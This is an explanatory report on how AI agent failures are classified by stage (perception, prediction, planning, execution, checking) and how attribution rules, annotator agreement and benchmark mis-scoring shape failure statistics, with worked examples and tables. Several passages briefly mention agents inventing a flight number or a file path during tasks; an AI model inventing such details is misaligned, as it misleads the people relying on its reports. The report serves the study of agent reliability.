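# Which errors of AI agents shrink with capability and which persist: perception, prediction, planning and execution

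## The agent loop, its four stages and the meaning of capability

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding on an action and carrying it out. The surroundings may be a web browser, a code repository, a kitchen or a road. In most software agents, a large language model makes the decisions; robots and self-driving cars rely on neural networks that also take in camera images. An agent can fail by misreading what is in front of it, misjudging what an action will cause, choosing the wrong steps, or carrying out the right steps badly. Whether better models will make a given failure rarer depends partly on its type and partly on what "better" means.

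The loop itself is simple. In ReAct, a design that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes a short thought, issues an action such as a search or a click, reads the observation that comes back, and starts again. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, found this pattern still underneath most agents. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write the loop out as a series of functions, which in slightly simplified notation run as follows:

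1. An observation x arrives, and the agent retrieves relevant context from its memory m: c = φ(x, m).
2. A reasoning function turns the observation and the context into a reading of the situation: r = R(x, c).
3. A planning function takes the goal g and proposes one or more actions: P(g, r, c).
4. The agent selects one action, u, from the plan.
5. A tool executes u and returns a result, o.
6. The agent adds the whole exchange, h = (x, u, o), to its memory: m′ = ψ(m, h).

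Nothing in this series predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. A forecasting function would take the situation and a candidate action and return a predicted result, ô. During planning, the agent could then compare candidate actions by their predicted results, and after acting it could compare ô with o. An agent may do all this implicitly, inside R or P, but the notation does not represent it separately.

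### Four stages and one booking

A stage is one function in the loop. Perception means picking out the relevant facts in what the agent observes. Prediction means foreseeing what an action will cause, or what people and other machines will do. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday, and the agent buys a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable. Any of the four stages could be to blame:

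- **Perception.** The results page has a column of fares and a column of conditions. The agent matches the cheapest fare with the "refundable" label from the row below.
- **Prediction.** The agent reads the page correctly and picks the cheap fare anyway, on the expectation that the "flexible" option at checkout will make it refundable. The option only allows a change of date.
- **Planning.** The agent sorts the flights by price and buys the first one. No step in its plan filters them by refund conditions.
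- **Execution.** The agent settles on the right flight, but its click lands one row too high.

The traveller sees the same wrong ticket each time, so the outcome alone does not show which stage failed. Prediction and planning errors are the hardest to tell apart. One workable test is whether a correct forecast would have changed the plan. The agent that misunderstood "flexible" would have chosen another fare had it known what the word meant, so its error was in prediction. The agent that never thought to filter had no false forecast to correct, so its error was in planning.

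Grounding means linking an agent's intended target to its location on the screen or in the scene. It falls between perception and execution. Some studies count a misplaced click as a failure to see where the button is and others as a failure to hit it, so the classification has to be stated each time.

Checking and recovery form a fifth function outside the four stages. Checking means testing whether a step or the whole task has succeeded, and recovery means getting back to a workable course after an error. In this example, the confirmation page says "non-refundable" in plain text, and an agent that reads it can cancel, if the seller allows that, and start again. If either checking or recovery fails, a small error in one of the four stages can make the whole task fail.

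### How published taxonomies divide the same ground

Researchers who classify agent failures mostly reach a division close to this one, though by different methods. *OSReward* (2026) covers agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, and its annotators tag each failed run with one or more types of error. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort failures into reasoning, control flow and action, which they divide into ten specific failure modes. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, name six capabilities that can be involved in a failure.

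| Stage | *OSReward* | Bi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception errors | No class; overlooked or misleading context counts as reasoning | Perception |
| Prediction | No class | No class | No class |
| Planning | Reasoning-and-planning errors | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Execution | Action errors, including grounding | Action | Actuation |
| Checking and recovery | No class; stopping too early and looping count as planning | Control flow, in part | Self-regulation |
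| Outside these stages | Memory errors; causes beyond the agent | – | Learning; interaction with people or other agents |

The rows match only roughly. *OSReward* classifies failing to notice an error pop-up as a perception error, although it could also be called a failure to check. It counts stopping before the task is done as a planning error, while Bi and colleagues count it as a control-flow error. The share of "planning errors" in two studies can therefore cover different sets of errors. Memory errors are also hard to classify. An agent that forgets on page six what it read on page two perceived the fact correctly at the time, and its later plan may be sound given what it still remembers.

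The empty row for prediction is more striking. Prediction is also missing from several other taxonomies that Qi and colleagues review. TRAIL, for instance, has categories for reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Lu and colleagues divide failures into task planning, task execution and response generation. Some taxonomies do include checking. Zhu and colleagues have a module for reflection, and MAST, a taxonomy for teams of agents, devotes one of its three main categories to verification and termination.

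A likely reason for the gap is that an agent's log seldom records what the agent expected to happen. It records what the agent saw, what it said it would do and what it did, so a false expectation looks to the annotator like a bad plan. If that is right, a count of zero prediction errors is weak evidence about how often agents predict badly, and some of the planning failures these studies report are prediction errors.

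### A function, not a component

One objection to this scheme is that it seems odd to assign errors to stages if the system has none. A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. No part of it passes a finished description of the scene to another part that plans. A ReAct agent is similar, because one language model writes both the thoughts and the actions.

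A stage is a function, and a system can perform a function without having a part dedicated to it. If a robot picks up the wrong cup from a crowded table, but picks up the right one once somebody puts a bright sticker on it, then better information about the scene fixed the error. The error was therefore in perception, however the network is wired. When nobody can run such a test, the evidence may not show which stage failed. An arm that stops two centimetres short of the cup may have misjudged the distance or moved imprecisely.

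The scheme of Li and colleagues shows how to classify by function in practice. They built it from 397 failure records in research papers and 1,196 in public discussions and code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Each failure gets a position on two independent axes. One axis marks when in the task it arose: in the underlying model, while interpreting the goal, while forming a strategy, during execution, or while composing the final answer. The other marks the capability at fault. (Li and colleagues call the points on the first axis "stages", but these are phases in time; the four stages defined above correspond to their capabilities.)

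Because the axes are independent, a reasoning failure can happen outside the planning stage. An agent exercises a capability throughout the task. The booking agent, for example, could reason badly when it interprets "cheapest" without counting the baggage fee, when it picks a search strategy, or when it summarises the result for the traveller. Annotators place each failure at the point where the defect entered, or at its first visible sign if they lack the evidence to trace it back that far. Independent annotators only partly agree on these placements.

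A third label records who or what was responsible. When a call to an airline's booking service fails, for example, the agent may have invented a flight number, or the service may have been down. Li and colleagues put both cases in the same cell (execution phase, actuation capability) and separate them by responsibility. That cell is the largest, with 827 of the 1,586 records that have a complete position. Among the 771 that come from GitHub, 61% were not caused by the agent. This matters to the question of which errors shrink with capability, because improving the model will not keep an airline's server running. A more capable agent could at most notice the outage and work around it.

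In the same data, the mix of failures depends on where researchers look. That cell holds 64.8% of the GitHub records but only 14.1% of those from the research literature, where perception and planning failures make up a larger share. Li and colleagues do not treat either figure as the true frequency of failures in use. Programmers file reports about crashes, which are much easier to see than a poor choice among flights.

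### What "more capable" can mean

An agent can improve in at least four ways. Its developer can increase scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. The developer can also train an existing model further without making it larger, for example by rewarding it for completed tasks. A user can have the model use more computing power for thinking, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Or an engineer can, without changing the model, improve the scaffold, which is the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and control loop.

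We have no reason to expect each of these to help every stage equally. A tool that enlarges part of a screenshot may stop an agent from misreading text but do nothing to fix a plan with a missing step. So a finding that "planning errors fell" is hard to interpret without knowing what changed.

In practice the four are hard to separate. Qi and colleagues describe how large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by reward, led the model DeepSeek-R1 to reason at greater length, check itself and backtrack, so further training also produced more thinking. Comparisons of successive models have the same problem. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reproduces guidance for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with a setting for how much it thinks. On low or medium it often beat earlier models on very high, so a larger allowance of thinking does not explain its improvement. Albayaydh and colleagues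 also cite a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more sampled attempts reliably raised success.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how fast the combined effect has changed. The benchmark contains 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

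In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 1.7% with a scaffold that works through typed commands and 0.8% with one that operates graphical programs. Changing the scaffold alone seems to have halved the score, though the difference is about two projects.

By July 2026, the best result was 16.1% according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The scaffold had changed along with the model. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents now had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first one revised it. Engineers added this checking stage outside the model,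 so the rise from 2.5% does not measure the models alone.

The latest jump on the index, and the largest, came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not amount to automating a profession.

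Between the two dates, the best agent's failure rate fell from 97.5% of projects to 58.7%. The index does not show which errors went away. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the 2025 work and found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, with some in more than one group. These categories describe the product and don't identify the error that caused each fault. A video that breaks off after eight seconds may come from a plan that left out most of the scenes, a rendering command that failed halfway, or a wrong prediction of how long the clip would run.

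## How a failure is assigned to a stage and counted

A figure such as "35% planning errors" depends on which of the errors in a failed run researchers blame for the failure, and on what they divide the count by. Researchers differ enough on the first choice to change which stage looks worst. The second choice can make a skill appear to get worse while it improves.

### Which error takes the blame

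Most failed runs contain many errors. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure they could find in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web, reads files and runs code. They found 295, almost seven per run. To assign each run a single cause, annotators need a rule for choosing among its errors.

A much-used rule comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at some step, replace it with a correct action, keep every earlier step and let the later ones adjust. Call the result τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

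Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

that is, if correcting it turns failure into success. When several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. *ReCast* (2026) still defines the root cause of a failure in essentially this way.

The annotators did not run this experiment but read the logs and judged what would have happened. When several agents had made mistakes, the annotators picked the most severe one, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective. Each of the three annotators was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. A label meant to mark the earliest decisive error may therefore mark the error that looked most responsible instead.

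Other groups look for slightly different things:

- Barke and colleagues take the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.
- Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, split each task into subtasks and take the first one that fails, ignoring slips that the agent corrects itself.
- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, start from the end of the run and trace back to the earliest step that introduces a new causal error.
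- *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) gives up the single culprit and labels every step that contributed.

Annotators following different rules often choose different errors in the same run. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When label marks an error that the agents recovered from by switching from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues chose a later error, when an agent invented a file path, because only then did the run become hopeless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares the step where each failure originated with the step marked by the Who&When label in 88 runs. The two steps matched in 40 runs, and the origin came later than the label in 11. In the other 37 the origin came earlier, typically by three steps, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan or the list of facts and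 the labelled step merely acted on it. An annotator might therefore record a planning error at the origin but an execution error at the labelled step. An AI model, Claude, did this annotation without a human check, so the exact split is provisional.

Some failures cannot be attributed to a single fault. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a second, causally independent fault also contributed.

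Allowing several labels per run avoids the forced choice, but it changes the ranking. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, had people label 536 failed runs both ways, with one primary category and with every category that applied:

| What went wrong | Primary category | Any category |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint of the task | 125 (23%) | 439 (82%) |
| Repeated itself or stalled | 69 (13%) | 288 (54%) |
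| Left a runtime problem unresolved | 203 (38%) | 289 (54%) |
| Plan, action and outcome did not match | 139 (26%) | 466 (87%) |

Unresolved runtime problems, such as a tool that returns an error, are the leading cause in the middle column and nearly the rarest in the right-hand column, even though both columns cover the same runs. An engineer's choice of column would therefore determine whether they started with tool errors or with agents whose actions do not follow their plans.

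Published figures for agreement between annotators vary considerably. The usual measure is kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their categories, on 30 runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 0.73 for the first incorrect step, which annotators mark whether or not it mattered. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report raw agreement of 94.6% on the broad category and 85.8% on the step, but their annotators verified a machine's proposed diagnosis, which may have biased them towards the same answer.

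Agreement also does not make a label correct. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts within one run, each with its own point of failure. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

### Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

The alternative is to run the experiment that the definition describes. Ma and colleagues replay a failed run up to the suspected error, change the instruction or the plan at that point, and let the agents continue. If the run then succeeds, that supports the diagnosis. On two sets of Magentic-One tasks, this made 18% and 28% of the failed runs succeed. Quite different changes could each make the same run succeed, which is a problem for any rule that assigns a failure to a single cause.

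A rescued run doesn't prove that the repaired step caused the failure, because language models behave differently from run to run and the failure might have disappeared without the repair. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks unchanged, the same failure came back in only 68% of the reruns. When they replayed everything before the failing step from a recording, it came back in 81%. An experiment therefore needs a control, and theirs was to make the same kind of repair at other steps. Repairing the step their method found suspicious rescued 108 of the 536 runs, compared with 20 for a random step and 7 for the last step. The location of the repair clearly matters, although about four in five runs still failed after the suspicious step was repaired.

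To measure how much a whole stage contributes to failure, researchers can give the agent that stage's correct output and see what still fails. They might give it a correct plan and count the mistakes it makes in carrying it out, or give it the exact position of every button. If the success rate is S without help and Sₖ with stage k supplied, then perfecting that stage would raise the success rate by Sₖ − S. This method doesn't require anyone to judge from a log which stage failed. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instead grades plans on their own, so good plans combined with poor task results suggest that the errors are in execution.

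It is hard to supply an agent with one thing and nothing else. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks from real code repositories, giving them either the problem description alone or the description together with detailed requirements and the names that the new code should use. With the extra information, OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 8.4% of tasks solved to 25.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 8.2% to 22.7%. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the tests check for particular names and so reject some valid solutions when agents aren't given the list. The results therefore don't show that two thirds of the successes depended on understanding the goal.

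One error can also hide another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs of a computer-use agent just before the error that people had identified. The agent completed 20 of the tasks when given only the history, and 46 when also given the human diagnosis and correction. An AI judge found that the original error was gone in 75 of the reruns with the diagnosis and correction, so at least 29 of them failed even without their supposed root cause.

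### Twenty-seven clicks on the same button

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in ServiceNow, a program companies use for internal requests. The agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, but the page did not change and still showed "No Results".

When an agent keeps clicking a button on a page that says "No Results", any stage could be responsible. The agent may have overlooked those words (perception), expected the next click to load something (prediction), had no other idea (planning), or missed the active part of the button (execution). It may also have had a sound plan but not noticed that the click had done nothing, which is a failure of checking.

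The attribution rules disagree even on when the error happened. If an agent repeats a click that was reasonable the first time, the Who&When rule points to the second click or a little later, because a step must be a mistake to be the decisive one. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) assign a repeated flawed strategy to the step that introduced it, which could well be the first click.

The papers also disagree on which category repetition belongs to. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) and *OSReward* count endless repetition of a failed subtask as a planning error. Bi and colleagues have a class called "Step Loop" under control flow, and *CodeTracer* (2026) gives "unproductive looping" its own label. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with another strategy, and as a checking failure if it has a workable plan but does not notice that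 its action had no effect. They classify the 27 clicks as a checking failure.

That distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the agent could have thought of, which a log may not record. Adding a line to the agent's input stating that the page has not changed could settle many cases. If the agent then tries something else, it had failed to check the page, but if it clicks again, it has a planning problem.

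Human annotators also find it hard to judge whether a run shows repeated or stalled progress. Luan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.37 for this category, against about 0.7 for each of their other three. Even when a failed run does repeat steps, that may not be why it failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied a standard list of failure types to runs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs, compared with 59% of the failed ones.

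### An audit of 150 recorded failures

All these rules work only if the run really failed. Dong and colleagues checked this on 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read every run with its screenshots and labeled it without seeing each other's labels. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The human labels decided those 104 cases, by majority vote where the groups differed, and the models' shared label stood for the other 46.

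| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Genuine | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (ServiceNow) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

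The verdict was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the automatic checker rejected its answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant found the search engine down and then encountered a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

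The samples per benchmark are small, so WebArena's 21.7% and WorkArena's zero are rough estimates. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it did not measure how often the same benchmarks accept bad work. The overall figure also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the rate of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7%, according to Claude, to 20.2%, according to one of the human groups.

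The Who&When dataset has a related fault. Wang and colleagues found in its logs that the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attribute 21 of these 25 failures to another agent, mostly the one browsing the web. In some of these runs, an agent may have made a genuine error before the cutoff, but better web browsing would not have prevented the cutoff.

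Dong and colleagues went on to diagnose the 122 genuine failures by the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful:

- **Checking and feedback: 48 (39.3%).** In 36 the agent repeated an action that had no effect, in 8 it stopped too early, and in 4 it skipped or botched a check.
- **Planning: 43 (35.2%).** This covers 20 planning loops, 18 violations of the task's specification and 5 plans that relied on features that did not exist.
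- **Execution and grounding: 17 (13.9%).** The agent chose the wrong control or place on the screen in 9, used a tool wrongly in 6, and lost track of earlier information in 2.
- **Other or ambiguous: 14 (11.5%).**

The scheme has no class for perception errors, so misread screens are counted in other classes. The low figure for execution and grounding therefore does not show that these agents read screens accurately.

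The order of the top two classes depends heavily on the rule for repetition. Planning loops and ineffective repeated actions together make up 56 of the 122 failures. Moving them all to one side or the other gives very different pictures:

| Stage | As published | All repetition counted as planning | All repetition counted as checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35% | 65% | 19% |
| Checking and feedback | 39% | 10% | 56% |
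| Execution and grounding | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Execution and grounding still account for a small part of these failures. As the agreement figures suggest, the audit can't settle whether planning or checking matters more. The two AI judges reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether a recorded failure was genuine, but only 0.41, which is moderate agreement, on the diagnosis.

The judges' verdicts also depended on screenshots. Without them, one judge changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, while the other changed 13 and detected 6 instead of 10. Studies that use only text logs probably count some failures caused by the benchmark as agent errors.

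### Error share and error rate

Even if every failure were labeled with the correct stage, there would still be two ways to report the results. A stage's error share is the fraction of failed runs that failed because of it. Its error rate is the fraction of all runs that failed because of it. Neither is the probability that the stage goes wrong when an agent reaches it.

Take a simplified agent that perceives, plans and executes once each, in that order, and whose run ends at the first failure. Let pₖ be the probability that stage k fails in a run that reaches it. The error rate of stage k is then

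rₖ = pₖ × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ₋₁),

and its error share is rₖ divided by the sum of all the error rates. A weak agent fails at perception, planning and execution with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A stronger one has 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10, so it is better at everything.

Of 100 runs by the weak agent, 40 fail at perception. The remaining 60 reach planning, where 18 (30%) fail. That leaves 42 for execution, where about 8 fail. Only 5 of the stronger agent's 100 runs fail at perception, so 95 reach planning, where about 24 fail.

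| Stage | Weak: fails when reached | Weak: error rate | Weak: error share | Strong: fails when reached | Strong: error rate | Strong: error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 40% | 40% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Planning | 30% | 18% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 66% |
| Execution | 20% | 8% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| All failures | – | 66% | 100% | – | 36% | 100% |

Planning's share of failures rises from 27% to 66%, and the proportion of all runs that fail at planning rises from 18% to 24%. Planning has become the bottleneck, even though the agent is now better at it. Among runs that reach the planning stage, the failure rate falls from 30% to 25%. More runs fail at planning because fewer fail earlier, at perception, so more reach the planning stage.

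The correct figure can be recovered if the study reports all the failures and the number of runs. It is the stage's failures divided by the runs that reached that stage, which is 18/60 = 0.30 for the weak agent and 23.75/95 = 0.25 for the strong one. The experimental method gives the same figure without any labels. The weak agent succeeds in 33.6% of runs, and would succeed in 48% if given a perfect plan. In this model, 1 − S/Sₖ is exactly the stage's own failure probability, which is 1 − 33.6/48 = 0.30 for the weak agent and 1 − 64.1/85.5 = 0.25 for the strong one.

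By the same arithmetic, perfect perception would raise the weak agent's success rate by only 22 points, from 34% to 56%, even though perception accounts for 40 of its failures per 100 runs. In the other 18 of those runs, the agent would go on to fail at planning or execution.

Real agents repeat the loop many times and sometimes recover from failures. Their stages are also not independent, because a task that is hard to perceive may also be hard to plan. These differences would change the numbers but not the direction of the distortion, as long as early failures prevent later ones.

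### The failure table of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues published counts that can easily lead to this mistake. They gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of each failed run, and it assigned each run one failure category. "Tool use" means that the agent misused its tools and submitted nothing, which is mostly an execution failure. "Wrong solution" means that the agent produced a well-formed program change that does not solve the problem, which is closer to a failure of planning or reasoning.

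The totals need checking first. The public set has 731 tasks, and each unresolved one should appear once, so each row's total should equal the number of unresolved tasks.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Unresolved tasks | Failures listed | Tool use | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 542 | 541 | 380 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 565 | 689 | 121 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 602 | 533 | 26 | 60 |
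| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 632 | 712 | 280 | 132 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 695 | 789 | 220 | 257 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 706 | 643 | 267 | 76 |

Only GPT-5's row fits. Three rows list too many failures, and GPT-4o's 789 failures exceed even the number of tasks. The table also conflicts with the paper's text, which gives Qwen3, a small open model, the highest rate of tool errors, at 42.0%. In the table, GPT-5's rate is 70% (380 of 541). The counts may come from different batches of runs. Given these mismatches, small differences between models in this table mean little.

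The contrast between Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 is too large to come from that alone. Qwen3, the weaker model, has more tool failures than wrong solutions (267 to 76), while Opus has more wrong solutions than tool failures (257 to 121). Opus's larger number of wrong solutions doesn't show that its judgement is worse, because more of its runs got far enough to produce one. A rough comparison excludes runs that ended without a submission, with code that would not run, or in the wrong file. Wrong solutions then make up 76 of Qwen3's 121 remaining runs (63%) and 257 of Opus's 492 (52%), with solved runs included in both totals. The calculation uses the faulty totals and assumes that the categories come in a fixed order, so only the direction of the difference is at all reliable.

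The other rows don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o solved under 5% of the tasks but has the same number of wrong solutions as Opus, 257. GPT-5 solved the most tasks but has by far the most tool-use failures. These ended more than half of all its runs, so their rate per run is high, as well as their share of its failures. General capability did not eliminate tool-use failures in this scaffold.

The limits on the runs may be part of the cause. The failure table comes from runs capped at 50 turns and two dollars, in which GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6%. In the paper's headline results, which mention no cost cap, they resolved 41.8% and 42.7% of the same tasks. The models' failure profiles therefore partly reflect the small budget.

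### Harder tasks change the mix too

Once agents have solved most of a benchmark, designers replace it with one that is harder in some particular way. If the same stronger agent from the worked example were given tasks on which planning fails half the time instead of a quarter, and nothing else changed, planning's share of its failures would rise from 66% to 83%.

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-Bench Verified, where leading models were passing 70%. They dropped small fixes and kept changes that averaged 107 lines across four files. Comparing a newer model's errors on Pro with an older model's errors on Verified would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the longer tasks.

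The mix of failures depends on the type of work as much as on its difficulty. In the runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, missing information from the user accounted for a third of the failures in customer service for a simulated shop, but none in Magentic-One's web and file tasks. Safety filters or access restrictions accounted for a fifth of the Magentic-One failures and none of the shop's. The agents also differed, so the type of work may not explain all of this difference. Song and colleagues kept the model fixed and still found different mixes in airline bookings, retail, file handling, sales records and medical records. Across all five combined, however, failures to gather the necessary information made up 30% of the total for GPT-4.1, 27% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length. The number of these failures could still have fallen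 a lot with capability, provided the other kinds fell as well.

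## Perception: reading the screen or the scene

An agent that works through a screen can misread what is there, overlook it, or understand it but still hit the wrong place, which is a grounding error. One of the failed desktop runs that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues annotated for *CUADebug* required a line chart of monthly sales. The chart wizard had "Points Only" highlighted, but the agent misread it as "Points and Lines", clicked through the remaining pages and produced a chart of unconnected dots. The agent would have produced the same chart if it had never looked at the option, or if it had noticed the problem, aimed for "Points and Lines" and clicked slightly too low.

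An agent's stated intention helps to distinguish misreading the screen from misplacing a click. If the agent wrote that it would click "Points and Lines" but clicked something else, it read the screen correctly and missed the target. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model, called a critic, that checks each click before it is made. The critic receives the screenshot with a mark at the exact coordinates, identifies what lies under the mark, predicts what the click would do, and compares that with the task. Earlier critics relied on the agent's stated intention, so they could approve a misplaced click if the intention was sensible. With the new critic, the average success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on web, phone and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. The critic also keeps a summary of the agent's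 progress, so not all of that gain came from better aim.

### Where two taxonomies draw the lines

CUADebug separates perception from "grounding and interaction", while *OSReward* includes bad coordinates in a broad class of action errors. The two also classify other errors differently. The table lists the visual errors in CUADebug's 204 failures, plus two kinds of error that CUADebug counts as reasoning, and shows which class each would fall under by *OSReward*'s definitions.

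| What the agent did | Runs | CUADebug | OSReward's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread visible text or a control | 8 | Perception | Perception |
| Overlooked something visible | 11 | Perception | Perception |
| Saw something that was not there | 2 | Perception | Perception |
| Attached information to the wrong item | 1 | Perception | Perception |
| Saw the content but mistook its meaning for the task | 14 | Perception | Perception or planning |
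| Aimed at the wrong place or element | 21 | Grounding | Action if it had the right element in mind |
| Used the wrong kind of click, drag or typing | 4 | Grounding | Action |
| Misread the screen's response to its own action | 7 | Reasoning | Perception |
| Chose the right action with the wrong parameters | 15 | Reasoning | Probably action |

In 14 runs, the largest and least visual perception group, the agent read the words correctly but did not understand what they meant for the task. OSReward's annotators could reasonably classify these errors as missing knowledge of the software. Depending on whether these 14 runs and the seven misread responses count as perception errors, the total across the 204 failures ranges from 22 to 43, compared with the 36 that CUADebug reports. Plain misreading is less common than any of these totals. The booking agent's mistake of matching a fare with the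 label from the next row occurs only once.

Wrong targets caused 8 of the 144 annotated failures of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet (6%), 6 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 of 30 for Qwen 3.5, an open Chinese model. These are shares of failures, not error rates across all runs, and the last two are based on very few runs. Claude attempted 361 tasks, and at least 25 of those runs (7%) failed through perception and 11 (3%) through grounding or interaction. Another 14 failures are missing from the annotated set, so the true rates may be a little higher.

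### The failures that AI judges miss

OSReward's annotators tagged 86% of 579 failed runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu with a reasoning or planning error. The other runs, about 80, failed through perception, action, memory or an outside cause. Because a run can carry several tags, the 86% may include runs in which the agent also misread the screen, either before or after making a bad plan. CUADebug, which allows one root cause per run, attributes 54% of failures to reasoning and control. The audit by Dong and colleagues attributed 13.9% to execution and grounding. All three studies point to planning as the larger problem, but the size of the gap depends on how errors are counted.

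Perception errors may be undercounted when an AI model does the labelling. *OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of whether a run had succeeded. On the 284 hardest runs, the judges had the most trouble with failures that depend on reading the screen. Their verdicts relied heavily on the agent's account of the run. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

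In one run, an agent looking up Nvidia stock on Yahoo Finance reached the correct statistics page but misread both the value of "Beta", a measure of volatility, and the period it covered. A reader of the text alone would see a sensible search followed by a confident answer. Bad plans are usually visible in the text, so a judge that relies on text will find planning errors more easily than visual ones.

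### From half the targets to nine in ten

Researchers can also test grounding on its own by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction, such as the name of a button, and checking whether it returns a point inside the right region. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues) is the standard difficult test. It uses professional software because the high-resolution displays and crowded layouts make the targets small. It has 1,581 targets in 23 programs, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026).

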